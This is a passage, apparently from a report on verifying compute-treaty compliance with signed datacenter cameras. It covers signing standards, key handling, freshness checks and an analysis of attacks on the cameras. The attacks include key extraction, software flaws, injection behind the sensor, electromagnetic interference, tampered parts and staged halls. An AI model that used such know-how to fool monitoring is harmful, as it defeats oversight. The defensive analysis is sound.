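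The June 2026 specification may also have no place for the verifier's challenge. Its body still describes a field for extra data, but its revision history lists that field as removed. The camera could instead write the challenge into a corner of the picture before compression, so that the signature would cover it.

### The standard for news and broadcasting

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) develops a standard mainly for published media. Its *Content Credentials* describes how to attach cryptographically verifiable information about a file's origin. This information is stored in a manifest, a signed list of statements about the file. In an example from C2PA, a camera's manifest for a photograph contains a thumbnail, information about the camera, and hashes that bind the photograph to the manifest. A successful check shows who signed the statements and that they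 haven't been altered since, but not that they are true.

For live video, the signer divides the stream into short segments, and C2PA offers two ways to sign them. In the first, which the Streaming Video Technology Alliance's *Manifest Box Validation* describes, every segment carries a full manifest and identifies the manifest of the segment before it. In the second, which the Alliance's *VSI/EMSG Validation* describes, the stream opens with one full manifest and a set of session keys, and each later segment carries only a small signature that the verifier checks against those keys.

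Session keys are short-lived signing keys that the signer can replace during a long stream. They save bandwidth, with an overhead of 0.56 per cent in Unified Streaming's *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* (2026), compared with about 5 per cent for full manifests in earlier work on low-bandwidth video. They could also improve security, because a stolen session key works only until it expires, while the camera's long-term key stays in its security chip.

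| Method | What the signature covers | How often | If a frame is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media Signing with hash list | Hashes of all frames in a group | Usually once per group, with long groups split at about five seconds | The verifier can identify the missing frame and check the others |
| Media Signing without hash list | One hash for the group | Same | The whole group fails |
| C2PA with full manifests | One segment and the previous manifest's identity | Every segment | The whole segment fails |
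| C2PA with session keys | One segment and its position in the stream | Every segment | The whole segment fails |

In live C2PA, a streaming server often signs the video. The documentation for Norsk, a live-video product, describes a default setting in which the server "signs whatever it's given". In a datacenter, the operator could replace the video before it reached the server, so the signature wouldn't show that the video came from the camera. ONVIF's method is the better starting point for a datacenter hall because the camera itself signs, and the verifier can still use a group of frames when one is missing.

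### How the camera gets its key

It is safest to generate a camera's key pair inside the camera, so that the private key never exists anywhere else. In TrustCAM, the TPM generates the pair during set-up, while staff have full control of the camera, and exports only the public key to a central database. Axis gives each camera its own signing key in protected storage, together with a second key that attests the first.

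*The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) describes Apple Reference Image, a system for authenticating iPhone photographs that puts the key in the image sensor. The sensor generates a key pair during manufacturing and, according to Apple, never releases the secret key. Apple certifies the sensor's public key and signs a record that ties the sensor to the phone's security processor, which has a separate key. A substitute sensor would not match the record.

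A state may not want to rely on the manufacturer of its rival's cameras. ONVIF allows the buyer to add a second signing key with its own certificate. The camera then sends both certificates in a message that it signs with the manufacturer's key. An inspectorate could use this option to certify the cameras in the hall. Each camera should generate the second key pair itself, so that the inspectorate never holds the private key.

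At installation, staff from both sides could watch the camera generate its key pair, and could write down the public key. Each side would then give the camera a random number to sign. A valid signature proves that the camera has the matching private key. The staff would also record the camera's serial number and position, and the value that starts the hash chain.

### Tying the key to approved software

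A security chip signs whatever the camera's software sends it, so the verifier also needs to know which software is running. With secure boot, each program checks the manufacturer's signature on the next one before starting it, beginning with code that nobody can change. A TPM can also keep a record of what has started. Before each program runs, the camera hashes it and updates a value in the chip:

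new value = H( old value, hash of the next program )

This is the same kind of chain as the one for video, so changing any program changes the final value. In attestation, the TPM signs the final value and the verifier compares it with the value for the approved software. The TPM can also encrypt a secret and release it only when the final value matches. If the camera needs this secret to sign, altered software cannot produce a signed feed.

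An attacker might wait until the check is over before altering the software. *Vronicle* (2021) describes a camera app that attests the phone before and after each recording to catch this. Both attestation reports include a hash of the same newly generated public key, which ties them to the same session. A datacenter camera never stops recording, so the verifier would have to repeat the attestation at intervals, perhaps once an hour and after every restart. An attacker who alters the software and restores it between two checks may still go undetected.

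Attestation shows which program is running but not what it does. Husain and Nguyen demonstrated this with two image-processing programs on a simulated cloud service. Both programs were on the approved list, passed the same attestation check and returned identical copies of 27 photographs. One secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data per photograph, enough to reconstruct a small version almost perfectly.

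Both sides would therefore have to inspect the camera's source code, compile it themselves and confirm that the result has the same hash as the program in the camera. This can be hard in practice. Husain and Nguyen cite an analysis of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which reported that outsiders could not match the published source code to the released programs in this way.

### Replacing and revoking keys

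Cameras break and certificates expire, so the verifier needs a way to accept new keys. In a routine replacement, the old key can sign the new public key together with the last hash, and the chain continues. If someone may have stolen the old key, the verifier can't trust this handover, because the thief could have signed it. Both sides would then have to enrol the camera again in person.

Revocation also raises doubts about old footage. ONVIF advises checking whether a certificate was valid on the claimed recording date, so that old video can still be verified after the certificate expires. But someone who steals the key can sign forged footage with any date. If the key leaks on 1 May, footage forged after that can carry an April date and a valid signature. The verifier can detect the forgery if it received hashes of the real April footage in April, because the forged frames won't match them.

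### Cameras with a smaller trusted part

The standards largely leave it to manufacturers to protect the path from the sensor to the signing chip. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) points out that secure key storage and signing already exist, but that a secure system must also account for what enters the part that signs. In an ordinary camera, much software and several chips handle the picture before it reaches that part. Researchers have tried to shrink the trusted part, the hardware and software that must work properly for the signature to mean anything.

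TrustCAM showed early on that signing need not slow a camera much. Signing lowered the frame rate by only about half a frame per second, because the TPM worked in parallel with the main processor. But Winkler and Rinner considered only attacks on software, and the TPM was a separate chip that signed what the main processor sent it. The stronger of the two camera designs in *Vronicle* runs the camera app in TrustZone, an isolated area of a phone's processor. The phone's ordinary operating system therefore no longer has to be trusted, but the sensor is still outside TrustZone.

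*FrameProv* (2020) proposes putting a tiny trusted component next to the sensor in a tamper-evident package. The component hashes each frame, writes the hash into the next frame as a row of pixels, and signs the last hash when the recording stops. Nobody had built a prototype when the paper was published.

In *ProvCam*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) went further and put the sensor, image processor, encoder, hashing and signing into one module, intended for a single sealed package. Their prototype on a programmable chip recorded 720p video at 60 frames a second with negligible effect on speed. They estimate that the security features need 53.8 million extra transistors, about 0.3 per cent of the 16 billion in a modern phone processor. During recording, these features added 0.587 watts to the 5.27 watts used by the ordinary video pipeline.

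Storing uncompressed frames inside the module would take a lot of memory, so ProvCam keeps them in the device's ordinary memory, which an attacker may control. The module hashes each frame as it leaves and again as it returns, and does not sign the video if the two hashes differ. Storing the frames outside the module reduced the extra hardware from 181.7 million transistors to 53.8 million. Liu and colleagues estimate that the module relies on at most a tenth as much trusted software as a comparable TrustZone camera.

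ProvCam signs a recording only once, when it ends, so a verifier who wanted to check one hour of a 92-day recording would need all of it. The camera module already links the hashes of successive frames, so signing the latest hash every second looks like a small change, though nobody seems to have tested it. ProvCam also assumes that the manufacturer is trustworthy and that no one can attack the inside of the package.

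Newer designs also start protecting the picture at the sensor. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) proposes encrypting and authenticating the data on the link from the sensor, processing them in a protected environment, and producing a signed C2PA file. In Apple Reference Image, the sensor signs the raw pixels before any processing. According to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026), users choose a special camera mode and can later send the raw image to Apple's servers for authentication. The servers also turn the raw pixels into a viewable photograph and sign it.

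Apple's approach would be hard to use for continuous video. Checking the sensor's signature requires all the raw pixels it covers. At ten bits per pixel, a 4K sensor at 30 frames a second produces about 27 terabytes a day, over 600 times as much as the compressed feed. It therefore seems more practical to compress the video before signing it and enclose the encoder in the trusted module, as ProvCam does.

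### Is the video new, and is it all there?

Even if every signature is valid, the operator might replay old groups as new, delay genuine ones, reorder them or delete some.

The verifier can use the counter and the link to the previous hash to detect groups that are out of order or missing from the middle of a recording. It can also detect a replay if it keeps a record of the last group it accepted. Suppose it has accepted group 4,000 and the operator then sends a complete recording from March that begins with group 1. Every link within that recording is correct, but group 1 does not follow group 4,000. Neither the counter nor the link can reveal that groups are missing from the end of a recording, because there is no later group to check against.

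A signed time reveals replays and delays if the camera's clock is right. The camera can't rely on the operator's network for the time, because the operator could set it wrong, but the camera's own clock will drift. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million gains or loses 1.7 seconds a day, or about two and a half minutes between the inspectors' visits on 1 March and 1 June.

The verifier can avoid relying on this clock by sending challenges. If it sends one at 12:00:00 and at 12:00:03 receives a signed group that includes it, the camera must have signed the group between those times. Apple Reference Image also records an earliest and a latest time.

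In a full hash chain, these limits extend to other groups. Everything after a challenge must be newer than the challenge, and everything before a hash must be older than the moment the verifier received it. Inspectors without a permanent connection could enter a challenge number on 1 March and copy the latest hash on 1 June. They would then know that the camera signed the whole chain between those dates, but they would still depend on its clock to tell when any particular hour of video was recorded.

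Operators may object to letting outsiders send data into a datacenter. They could instead use a public randomness beacon, which publishes a new unpredictable number at regular intervals. The operator passes the latest number to the camera, and the verifier looks up when the beacon published it. A beacon that publishes once a minute can date the video only to within about a minute. Rival states could combine numbers from two beacons so that neither state could know the result in advance.

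To catch deletions at the end of the video, the verifier needs to know when to expect the next message. Once a second, the camera can send a heartbeat, a short signed message with the latest hash, counter and time. If heartbeats stop, the verifier knows within seconds. After the verifier receives a heartbeat, the operator can't delete or replace the matching video without causing a mismatch with the heartbeat's hash.

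| Check | Replay | Delay | Reordering | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to previous hash | Yes, if the verifier kept the last hash | No | Yes | In the middle, but not at the end |
| Counter | Yes, if the verifier kept the last count | No | Yes | In the middle, but not at the end |
| Camera's clock | Yes, if the clock is right | Yes, if the clock is right | Yes | Shows a gap, but not a missing end |
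| Verifier's challenge | Yes | With a deadline | Yes, with a new number for each group | With a deadline |
| Randomness beacon | Yes, for video older than one interval | With a deadline | Only between intervals | No |
| Heartbeat on a fixed schedule | No | Yes | No | Yes, including at the end |

If a network fault interrupts the heartbeats, a camera with its own storage can continue the chain and send the missing groups afterwards. The verifier can then confirm that the record is complete, but not that the camera signed each group on time. These checks also can't detect injected video, because the camera signs it with a current counter and challenge.

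### How much data this takes

The cost of signing is tiny compared with the cost of the video. At 4 megabits, or 500,000 bytes, a second, one camera produces

500,000 × 86,400 seconds = 43.2 gigabytes a day

A hall with 200 cameras produces 8.64 terabytes a day. Over the 92 days between visits, this comes to about 795 terabytes. A 64-byte signature every second adds

64 × 86,400 = 5.5 megabytes a day

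for each camera, or about 0.013 per cent. ONVIF's list of hashes takes more space. At 30 frames a second and 32 bytes per hash, it adds about 83 megabytes a day, which is still only 0.2 per cent of the video. The share is larger if the encoder splits frames into several pieces, because the camera then hashes each piece separately.

Checking the feeds also takes little computing power. The verifier has to hash a total of 100 megabytes of video a second from the 200 cameras. The laptop that Winkler and Rinner used in 2010 hashed 40 kilobytes in 0.3 milliseconds, or about 130 megabytes a second, with an older hash function. One ordinary modern computer should therefore be able to keep up.

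Sending all the video to the verifier would take a constant 800 megabits a second. A heartbeat with a 64-byte signature, a 32-byte hash, a counter and a timestamp is only about 112 bytes, so the heartbeats from all 200 cameras need less than 0.2 megabits a second. The operator could keep the video on site and hand over only the hours the verifier asks for, which the verifier would check against the hashes it already has.

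## Can the video be altered before it is signed?

Hash chains and heartbeats protect video only after the camera signs it. An operator can alter the picture inside the camera before then, or obtain the device key and sign video that no camera recorded. Researchers have done both with commercial products, sometimes using cheap equipment.

### Why the operator is a strong attacker

The operator has the camera in its own building for years, while a thief who wants to copy someone's security token may have only a few hours before the owner notices it is gone. The operator also controls the power, the temperature, the network and who is in the hall at night, and 92 days may pass between inspections. If the operator is a state, it can also use chip engineers and well-equipped laboratories.

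The operator can also practise on copies, as Cankaya warned. Suppose it buys 100 cameras of the same model for $10,000 each, which is little beside the billions that Scher and Thiergart think states might spend on defeating verification. It tries an attack on all 100 and finds no trace on any of them. If the true chance of leaving a trace were 3 per cent, the chance of 100 clean attempts would be

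0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The operator can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the chance of detection is below 3 per cent. In the earlier example, where a party gains 10 by cheating and loses 100 if caught, cheating is worthwhile whenever the chance of detection is below 10 per cent. Rehearsal could tempt even a cautious party to cheat. But the operator can rehearse only against checks it knows about, so inspectors have some reason to vary their checks.

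An operator has five main ways to falsify video before the camera signs it.

| Attack | What it achieves | Access it needs | Trace it leaves | Main counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting the device key | Valid signatures on any video, made anywhere | Usually minutes or hours at the signing chip | Perhaps a damaged housing, nothing in the video | A chip that keeps the key inside, in a housing that erases it on intrusion |
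| Replacing the software | The camera signs altered frames | The network or the camera's circuit board | A different hash at the next attestation | Secure boot and repeated attestation |
| Injection behind the sensor | The camera signs stored or invented video | The wiring inside the housing | An added part, perhaps a short break in the video | A sensor that signs or authenticates its own data |
| Light or electromagnetic signals | A blinded camera or a distorted picture | A position near the camera | Glare, stripes or false colours | Shielding and covered pixels that detect interference |
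| Parts altered in manufacture | A hidden way to do any of the above | The factory or the delivery route | Perhaps none outside the chip | Parts from several makers, and samples taken apart |

### Extracting the device key

In 2002, Canon began selling kits that check whether anyone has altered a photograph since the camera took it. The camera computed a keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the calculation. Unlike a signature, a keyed hash is made and checked with the same key. In *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010), the Russian security company ElcomSoft reported that it had extracted the keys from Canon cameras and used them to compute hashes for altered photographs, which then passed Canon's own check.

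*Forging Canon Original Decision Data* (Sklyarov, 2011) describes how badly Canon managed its keys. Older cameras of the same model had keys that differed only by a serial number, which anyone could read in the photograph's file. Newer cameras each had their own secret, but a forger who extracted one camera's secret could still make photographs that seemed to come from any other. Sklyarov thought Canon could not fix the cameras already on sale. For future models, he advised moving the calculation into a separate chip that doesn't expose the key, and preventing the camera from running other people's code. He reported the problem to Canon in September 2010 and had not received a reply when he gave his talk the following spring.

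ElcomSoft (2011) then reported the same kind of failure at Nikon. It extracted a signing key from a Nikon camera, produced forged images that passed Nikon's verification software, and listed nine affected models. Nikon did not respond either. ElcomSoft sells forensic software and had an interest in the publicity, but it published the forged images for both makers, so anyone with the verification software could test the claim. Both systems failed because the key could be extracted from the camera, not because the hash functions were broken.

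A separate chip is a big improvement, but it can also leak its key. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security laboratory NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on Infineon's secure elements (small chips that generate keys and sign with them). The duration of one step in the signature calculation depended on a secret number, and a probe close to the chip could detect the difference in the chip's weak electromagnetic field. A few minutes of measurements were enough to recover the key. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest level.

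Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a token for logging in to websites, and showed that the flaw extended to Infineon's TPMs, the type of chip that signed the video in TrustCAM. He had first worked out the calculation on a smart card that had a similar chip and could run his own programs. An operator could prepare in a similar way. The YubiKey's maker has since switched cryptographic libraries. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security firm NCC Group set out to reproduce the attack.

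These attacks usually require the attacker to get close to the chip, which can leave marks. According to Tangem's *Side-Channel Analysis on Secure Elements*, a different attack, on an NXP chip in a Titan login token, took several hours and about $13,000 of equipment. The attacker had to open the plastic casing, which left visible damage, but the token still worked. An inspector might notice similar damage on a camera. The video would show no sign of the attack, and Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, makes the same point about stolen attestation keys.

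Every camera should therefore have its own key, so that a thief has to repeat the work for each one. A camera could also carry two signing chips from different makers and require both signatures, perhaps using the second key that ONVIF's standard allows. A flaw like EUCLEAK would then expose only one of the two keys a forger needs. Two chips would not protect against injection, because both would sign the same false picture.

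### Replacing or misusing the camera's software

Sklyarov could also run his own code on a Canon camera's processor. An attacker who can do that doesn't need to extract the key, because the altered program can send the signing chip any frames the attacker chooses. Secure boot and attestation are the standard defences, but they don't help when the approved software itself contains the flaw, as Nikon discovered in 2025.

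Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera in a software update on 27 August of that year. The camera can combine several exposures into one picture, and the photographer may choose a stored file as the first exposure. Z System User's *Nikon Z System News and Commentary* explains that the camera signed the combined picture without checking whether this file was authentic. Adam Horshack, who found the flaw, used it to obtain a valid signature for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the result was an exact digital copy of the AI image, with no need to photograph a screen.

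The mistake in this case was to assume that any picture the camera signs must have come through its lens. Nobody stole a key or replaced any software, so attestation would have correctly confirmed that the camera was running Nikon's official program.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September in an email to customers, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. It announced the suspension publicly the next day, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). The suspension prevented only new users from installing certificates. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon then decided to revoke every certificate it had issued. Other checking websites still accepted the false images,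 according to heise online's *Photo news*. A treaty verifier would at least need to update only its own checking software.

A datacenter camera can avoid this kind of flaw by having fewer features, since it doesn't need to combine exposures, read files from a memory card or edit anything. If the signing program accepts frames only from the sensor, the two sides have fewer input paths to examine.

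### Attacks on attestation itself

Intel and AMD sell processors with protected areas that encrypt a program's data in memory to hide it even from the machine's owner. The processor can attest to a distant party that a program is running in such an area. This attestation also depends on a key, and attackers with physical access have extracted such keys from server processors.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe in *TEE.fail* how they defeated this protection. They put a device they had built between a server's processor and one of its memory modules and watched the encrypted traffic. The encryption was deterministic, so writing the same value to the same place always produced the same encrypted text. By recognising repeated values, they recovered an attestation key from an Intel machine with every security update installed. They could then produce false attestations for programs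 with no protection and pass off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own.

Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. KU Leuven researchers built a module for a related attack, called Battering RAM, for less than 50 euros.

The manufacturers did not dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no countermeasures. In its reply to the earlier attacks, Intel mentioned an additional mode that checks memory integrity and can provide more protection. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers the encryption in current processors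 impossible to fix with an update.

These replies make sense for cloud computing, where the datacenter's operator is supposed to guard the machines, but in treaty verification the operator is the party under suspicion. Verifiers should therefore give little weight to a server processor's attestation unless someone other than the operator controls physical access to the server.

A camera can avoid this attack if its signing key never leaves the chip, even for the device's own memory. ProvCam also protects the picture by checking frames stored outside the module. To counter the attack on servers, some users now accept attestations only from listed processors in buildings known to be secure. An inspectorate could take a similar approach to cameras by enrolling each one in person and accepting no other keys.

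### Injection behind the sensor

In most cameras, the image sensor sends its pixels to the processor over a short link that follows the CSI-2 specification. In its standard form, the link is not encrypted, and the processor cannot check where the data came from. Jang points out that shops openly sell adapters that convert an ordinary computer's video output into this format. An attacker who connects one in place of the sensor can feed in any video, and the camera will sign it.

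To replace the video before it is signed, the operator must open the camera's housing, disconnect the sensor and connect the new source without a noticeable gap in the feed. The added part stays in the camera until someone removes it, so an inspector who opens the housing before then could find it.

The MIPI Alliance, the industry body responsible for CSI-2, has published specifications that protect this link, mainly for driver-assistance systems in cars. According to Jang, the sensor and the processor first check each other's identity and agree on temporary keys. The sensor then attaches a keyed hash to its data, and the processor rejects data that don't match. Counters can prevent an attacker from replaying old frames. The simpler of the two main profiles only authenticates the data, while the other can also encrypt them. A verifier could use the simpler one, since authenticity matters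 more for its purposes than keeping the data on this link secret.

A 16-byte keyed hash for each frame adds only 480 bytes a second to about 311 megabytes a second of raw 4K pixels. But the camera needs hardware fast enough to compute the hash over all those pixels.

Authenticated links between sensors and processors are also well established. MacRumors' *Touch ID and A7 Secure Enclave Detailed in Updated Apple Security Document* (2014) describes how the iPhone's fingerprint sensor and security processor used a built-in shared key to set up an encrypted, authenticated connection. But the MIPI specifications protect the picture only as far as the processor. Altered software there can still replace the picture before it is signed, so the camera needs both the protected link and a trustworthy signing program.

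Apple Reference Image goes further because the sensor itself signs the pixels, so an adapter in the wiring would have no key to sign its false frames. TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) reports that the sensor restarts in a special mode to do this. Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works* adds that this mode prevents the sensor's own firmware from changing the data.

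An attacker might still try to replay real frames that the same sensor signed earlier. As Husain and Nguyen describe, the sensor's signature also covers a digest of timestamp information, so an old frame stays tied to its original time. Apple's servers run a neural network that scores whether the pixels look like the output of an iPhone sensor, and Apple can revoke single images or everything from one sensor. In a datacenter, the timestamp would probably be more useful than the score, because an operator can record hours of typical footage from the real sensor and replay it later.

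Some wiring remains inside any sensor. *Lightweight True In-Pixel Encryption with FeFET Enabled Pixel Design for Secure Imaging* (2026) warns that attackers can probe this wiring even when the external connection is encrypted, and proposes encrypting the signal within each pixel. This mainly defends against spying. Encryption alone does not prove that data are unaltered, so a verifier would still need a keyed hash or a signature.

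### Disturbing the sensor from outside

An operator may be able to affect the picture without opening the camera. The crudest method is to shine a bright light into the lens, but this washes out the picture, and anyone viewing the footage would obviously ask what happened at that time.

Electromagnetic signals can do more. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* is about CCDs, an older type of sensor still common in science and industry. A CCD collects light as electric charge and moves that charge along a long path before measuring it. A transmitter tuned to the sensor can add charge along the way:

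measured value = amplifier gain × (charge from light + charge from the attacker)

*Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021) explains that the sensor cannot distinguish the charge created by light from the charge an attacker induces with an electromagnetic signal. By varying the signal in time with the sensor's readout, the attacker can control individual pixels and draw a pattern into the picture. Because the attack only adds charge, it seems better suited to adding a bright shape than to removing a person from an aisle.

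Most modern cameras use CMOS sensors, which generally resist such precise control. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) reports that attacks on these sensors typically produce visible faults, most often purple stripes. An attacker could use these faults to spoil the footage of a particular hour but would struggle to make a moving rack look still. Verifiers therefore have a good reason to choose CMOS cameras.

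The sensor can also help detect the interference. Many sensors have a border of optically black pixels, which are covered to block light. They should produce almost no signal, so an unexpected one suggests that it did not come through the lens. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) proposes monitoring these pixels either in the camera's image-processing firmware or, if the sensor's maker gives access to the values, in separate software. A leading sensor manufacturer and a leading vendor in Asia confirmed that this is feasible. The camera could include these readings in the data it signs, so that the verifier can examine them itself.

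A metal housing keeps out much of any interference, though it needs an opening for the lens. The remaining risk is that an operator blinds a camera for ten minutes and blames a faulty lamp or power supply. Cameras with overlapping views would make this less useful.

### Parts altered in manufacture

A rival state might also tamper with the camera before inspectors receive it. Someone at the factory could add a circuit that replaces the picture on a secret signal or slowly leaks the device key. The camera would still pass every ordinary test, and attestation would not help much if it came from the altered chip.

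A weakened random number generator would be harder to notice than an extra circuit. A good device key is one of about 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. Suppose that an altered chip chooses from only 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tests a billion candidates a second against the public key would need at most

2⁴⁰ ÷ 10⁹ ≈ 1,100 seconds

or about 18 minutes. The operator could then find the key without ever touching the camera, and the keys would still look random to anyone who inspected a few of them.

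The failures above were accidents, and they don't show that anyone has planted such a flaw in a camera. EUCLEAK does suggest that certification is a weak defence, because if an accidental weakness went unnoticed through about 80 evaluations, a deliberately hidden one might too. Choosing cameras at random from a large stock makes it harder for an attacker to tamper in advance with the ones that will be used, and taking some of them apart may expose altered chips. Requiring signatures from two chips with unrelated supply chains forces an attacker to infiltrate both.

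### Housings that erase the key

Extraction and injection usually require someone to open the camera, so a tamper-responding housing can provide much of the protection. The housing contains a mesh of fine wires around the electronics and a battery-powered circuit that monitors the mesh. If a drill or blade breaks a wire or bridges two of them, the circuit erases the device key. If the wires are 0.2 millimetres apart, for example, a drill bit 0.5 millimetres wide can't pass between them. Banks have long used similar protection for the machines that hold their most important keys.

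Erasing the signing key works even when no inspector is near. The camera can't sign after the erasure, so the heartbeats stop and the verifier learns of the intrusion within seconds. To avoid this, an attacker must defeat the mesh before it triggers the erasure, perhaps by finding its weak points on purchased copies. Extreme cold can preserve the contents of some memory chips for a while after they lose power, so designers add temperature sensors that trigger the erasure early.

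The lens complicates the design because an opaque mesh can't cover it. A single small package like the one ProvCam proposes, with the sensor's glass as the only opening, would be easier to protect.

Protected housings can also erase a camera's key by mistake. If each of 200 cameras has a 1 per cent chance of this a year, the hall will have about two mistaken erasures a year, and both sides will have to enrol each affected camera again. An operator could trigger an erasure on purpose and call it another fault. To deter this, the verifier could require staff to leave the affected aisle untouched until inspectors have examined the camera.

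A physically unclonable function (PUF) lets a chip avoid storing its key permanently, so there is no stored key to find when the power is off. Tiny manufacturing differences give each chip its own pattern. When some types of memory receive power, for instance, each cell settles on 0 or 1, and most cells settle the same way every time. The chip corrects the few that change and computes its key from the result.

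Engineers can also build the PUF into the protective foil around the electronics and derive the key from the foil's electrical properties. A hole in the foil changes those properties, so the chip can no longer compute the right key. This works without a battery. But a PUF does not solve the problem that EUCLEAK exposed, because the key still exists inside the chip whenever the chip signs, and a probe may pick up traces of it then.

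An ordinary seal has to keep the evidence of a break until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to repair the seal or replace it with a copy. Roger Johnston, who led teams that tested seals at the Los Alamos and Argonne national laboratories, proposed that the device instead hold a secret from the beginning and erase it upon intrusion, an approach he called "anti-evidence". If the device can't supply the secret when the inspector asks for it, someone has opened the device. To hide the intrusion, the attacker would have to restore information they never had.

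If breaking into the camera triggers sensors that erase a secret, the intruder has to guess the secret to fool the inspector. One guess at a random four-digit number has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and guessing a 128-bit secret is practically impossible. A signed camera's device key already serves as such a secret, so every valid heartbeat is evidence that the camera has not yet erased it. This argument fails if the attacker can read the secret before it is erased or get in without triggering the sensors, so inspectors should still examine the housing even when all the signatures are valid.

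### Cameras that watch one another

Someone who wants to open a camera in the hall has to walk up to it first. If each camera is in view of two others, which extends Avellar and Grunewald's recommendation, the operator can't begin without appearing on a signed feed. This holds whichever camera the operator physically attacks first, because the two cameras that view it are still working.

Suppose each of the two watching cameras gives the verifier a 30 per cent chance of noticing something wrong. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is

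1 − 0.7² = 0.51

In practice, the cameras won't be fully independent. One technician's back may block two cameras' views, and one power cut may stop both. An operator can also disguise the attack as a repair, so work on cameras needs the same advance notice and close filming as work on servers. Having cameras watch each other doesn't protect against a software flaw that an attacker can exploit over the network in all 200 at once. Using models from different makers reduces that risk but gives both sides more software to inspect.

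### What a stolen key means for old footage

When someone steals a device key, the verifier has to decide what to do with video the camera has already signed. Nikon responded to the Z6III flaw by revoking all certificates, including those of honest photographers. Doing the same in a datacenter could invalidate months of genuine evidence, which would hurt an honest operator as much as the verifier.

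Hashes that the verifier received when the video was recorded protect old video from later forgery. But the verifier has no such hashes if the operator allows no permanent connection and hands over the video only at the next inspection. A thief who obtains the signing key on 1 May can then forge the video from March and April as well.

Forward-secure keys prevent this by changing the secret regularly and erasing the old one. In a simple version, the camera starts with a secret *k(1)* and computes a new one each midnight:

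*k(j+1)* = H( *k(j)* )

The camera derives each day's signing key from that day's secret, which is a hash of the previous day's secret. When both sides install the camera on 1 March, it lists the public keys for all 92 days, and the inspectors take the list with them. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so a thief who finds the secret for 1 May can't recover the secrets for the 61 days of March and April. Cryptographers have also designed schemes in which a single public key stays valid for the whole period.

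The thief can still compute the secrets for the remaining 31 days, so the verifier must distrust the feed from 1 May until both sides enrol the camera again. Changing the secret every hour would shorten the period in doubt before the theft from a day to an hour. The list would then have 2,208 public keys of 32 bytes each, about 71 kilobytes in total.

The verifier also needs to know when the theft happened. If inspectors find a damaged camera on 1 June and have no other evidence, the attack may have happened on any day since their last visit. A tamper-responding housing or a second camera can show when it happened. Forward security helps more when someone publishes a new flaw in the signing chip, because an operator that learns of the flaw in May can't use it to forge signed video from March.

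The camera must actually erase the old secrets. Flash memory often writes new data to a different place and leaves the old data behind for a time, so overwriting a secret may not erase it. Apple describes an area of storage that a device can address directly and wipe securely. This supports forward security, but by itself it doesn't protect against someone who physically holds the device. An attacker who has controlled the camera since 1 March can also copy each secret before it is erased at midnight, so erasure doesn't protect those secrets.

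## Can a genuine camera be shown a false scene?

The camera signs whatever its image sensor records, whether or not the scene is real, complete and in the declared building. An operator that can't extract the device key or inject video behind the sensor can therefore falsify the scene without tampering with the camera. This may well be cheaper, and it leaves no evidence inside the camera housing for an inspector to find.

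### Four ways to stage a hall

Suppose the operator wants to take the 12,800 accelerators out of its 200 racks and use them elsewhere while the feed shows an untouched hall. At an assumed $30,000 each, they are worth $384 million. The staging costs below are also rough guesses, meant only to show scale.

The operator could put a picture in front of every lens. A printed photo might work for an aisle where nothing moves, but it would fail as soon as a technician was due to walk past, so a screen is the more serious threat. At $5,000 per camera for a sharp screen, an optical adapter and a small computer, fooling 200 cameras would cost $1 million.

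It could also build a duplicate hall and move the cameras there. The racks could be empty as long as their doors looked right. The building might cost $10 million. Staff would have to fake repairs there, because a hall where nothing ever breaks would look suspicious.

A simpler option is to fill the real hall with decoys, like the dummy servers that American prosecutors say smugglers used. The hall holds 1,600 servers, so empty cases at $500 each would cost $800,000. Old or idle machines with their fans running would be more convincing.

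Everything on camera could also be real while the forbidden work happens where no camera points. The 2,600 hidden accelerators in the earlier power example drew 3.4 megawatts. At $10 million per megawatt, a room for them would cost $34 million, not including the chips.

| Staging | Rough cost | How long it must last | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen before each lens | $1 million | Until the racks return, or one night if it covers a single job | Another camera's view, tests with light or depth, a surprise visit |
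| Duplicate hall | $10 million or more | Until the cameras and racks return | Evidence of the camera's location, an inspector who fails to appear on the feed |
| Decoys in the real hall | Under $1 million | Until the real servers return | An opened case, chips that can't identify themselves, power readings |
| Hidden room | $34 million plus chips | As long as the work continues | Construction work, power and heat, people who know about it |

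Even the most expensive of these costs less than a tenth of what the accelerators are worth, so cost alone will not deter operators. The verifier has to rely on the risk of exposure to deter them.

### The deception at Dimona

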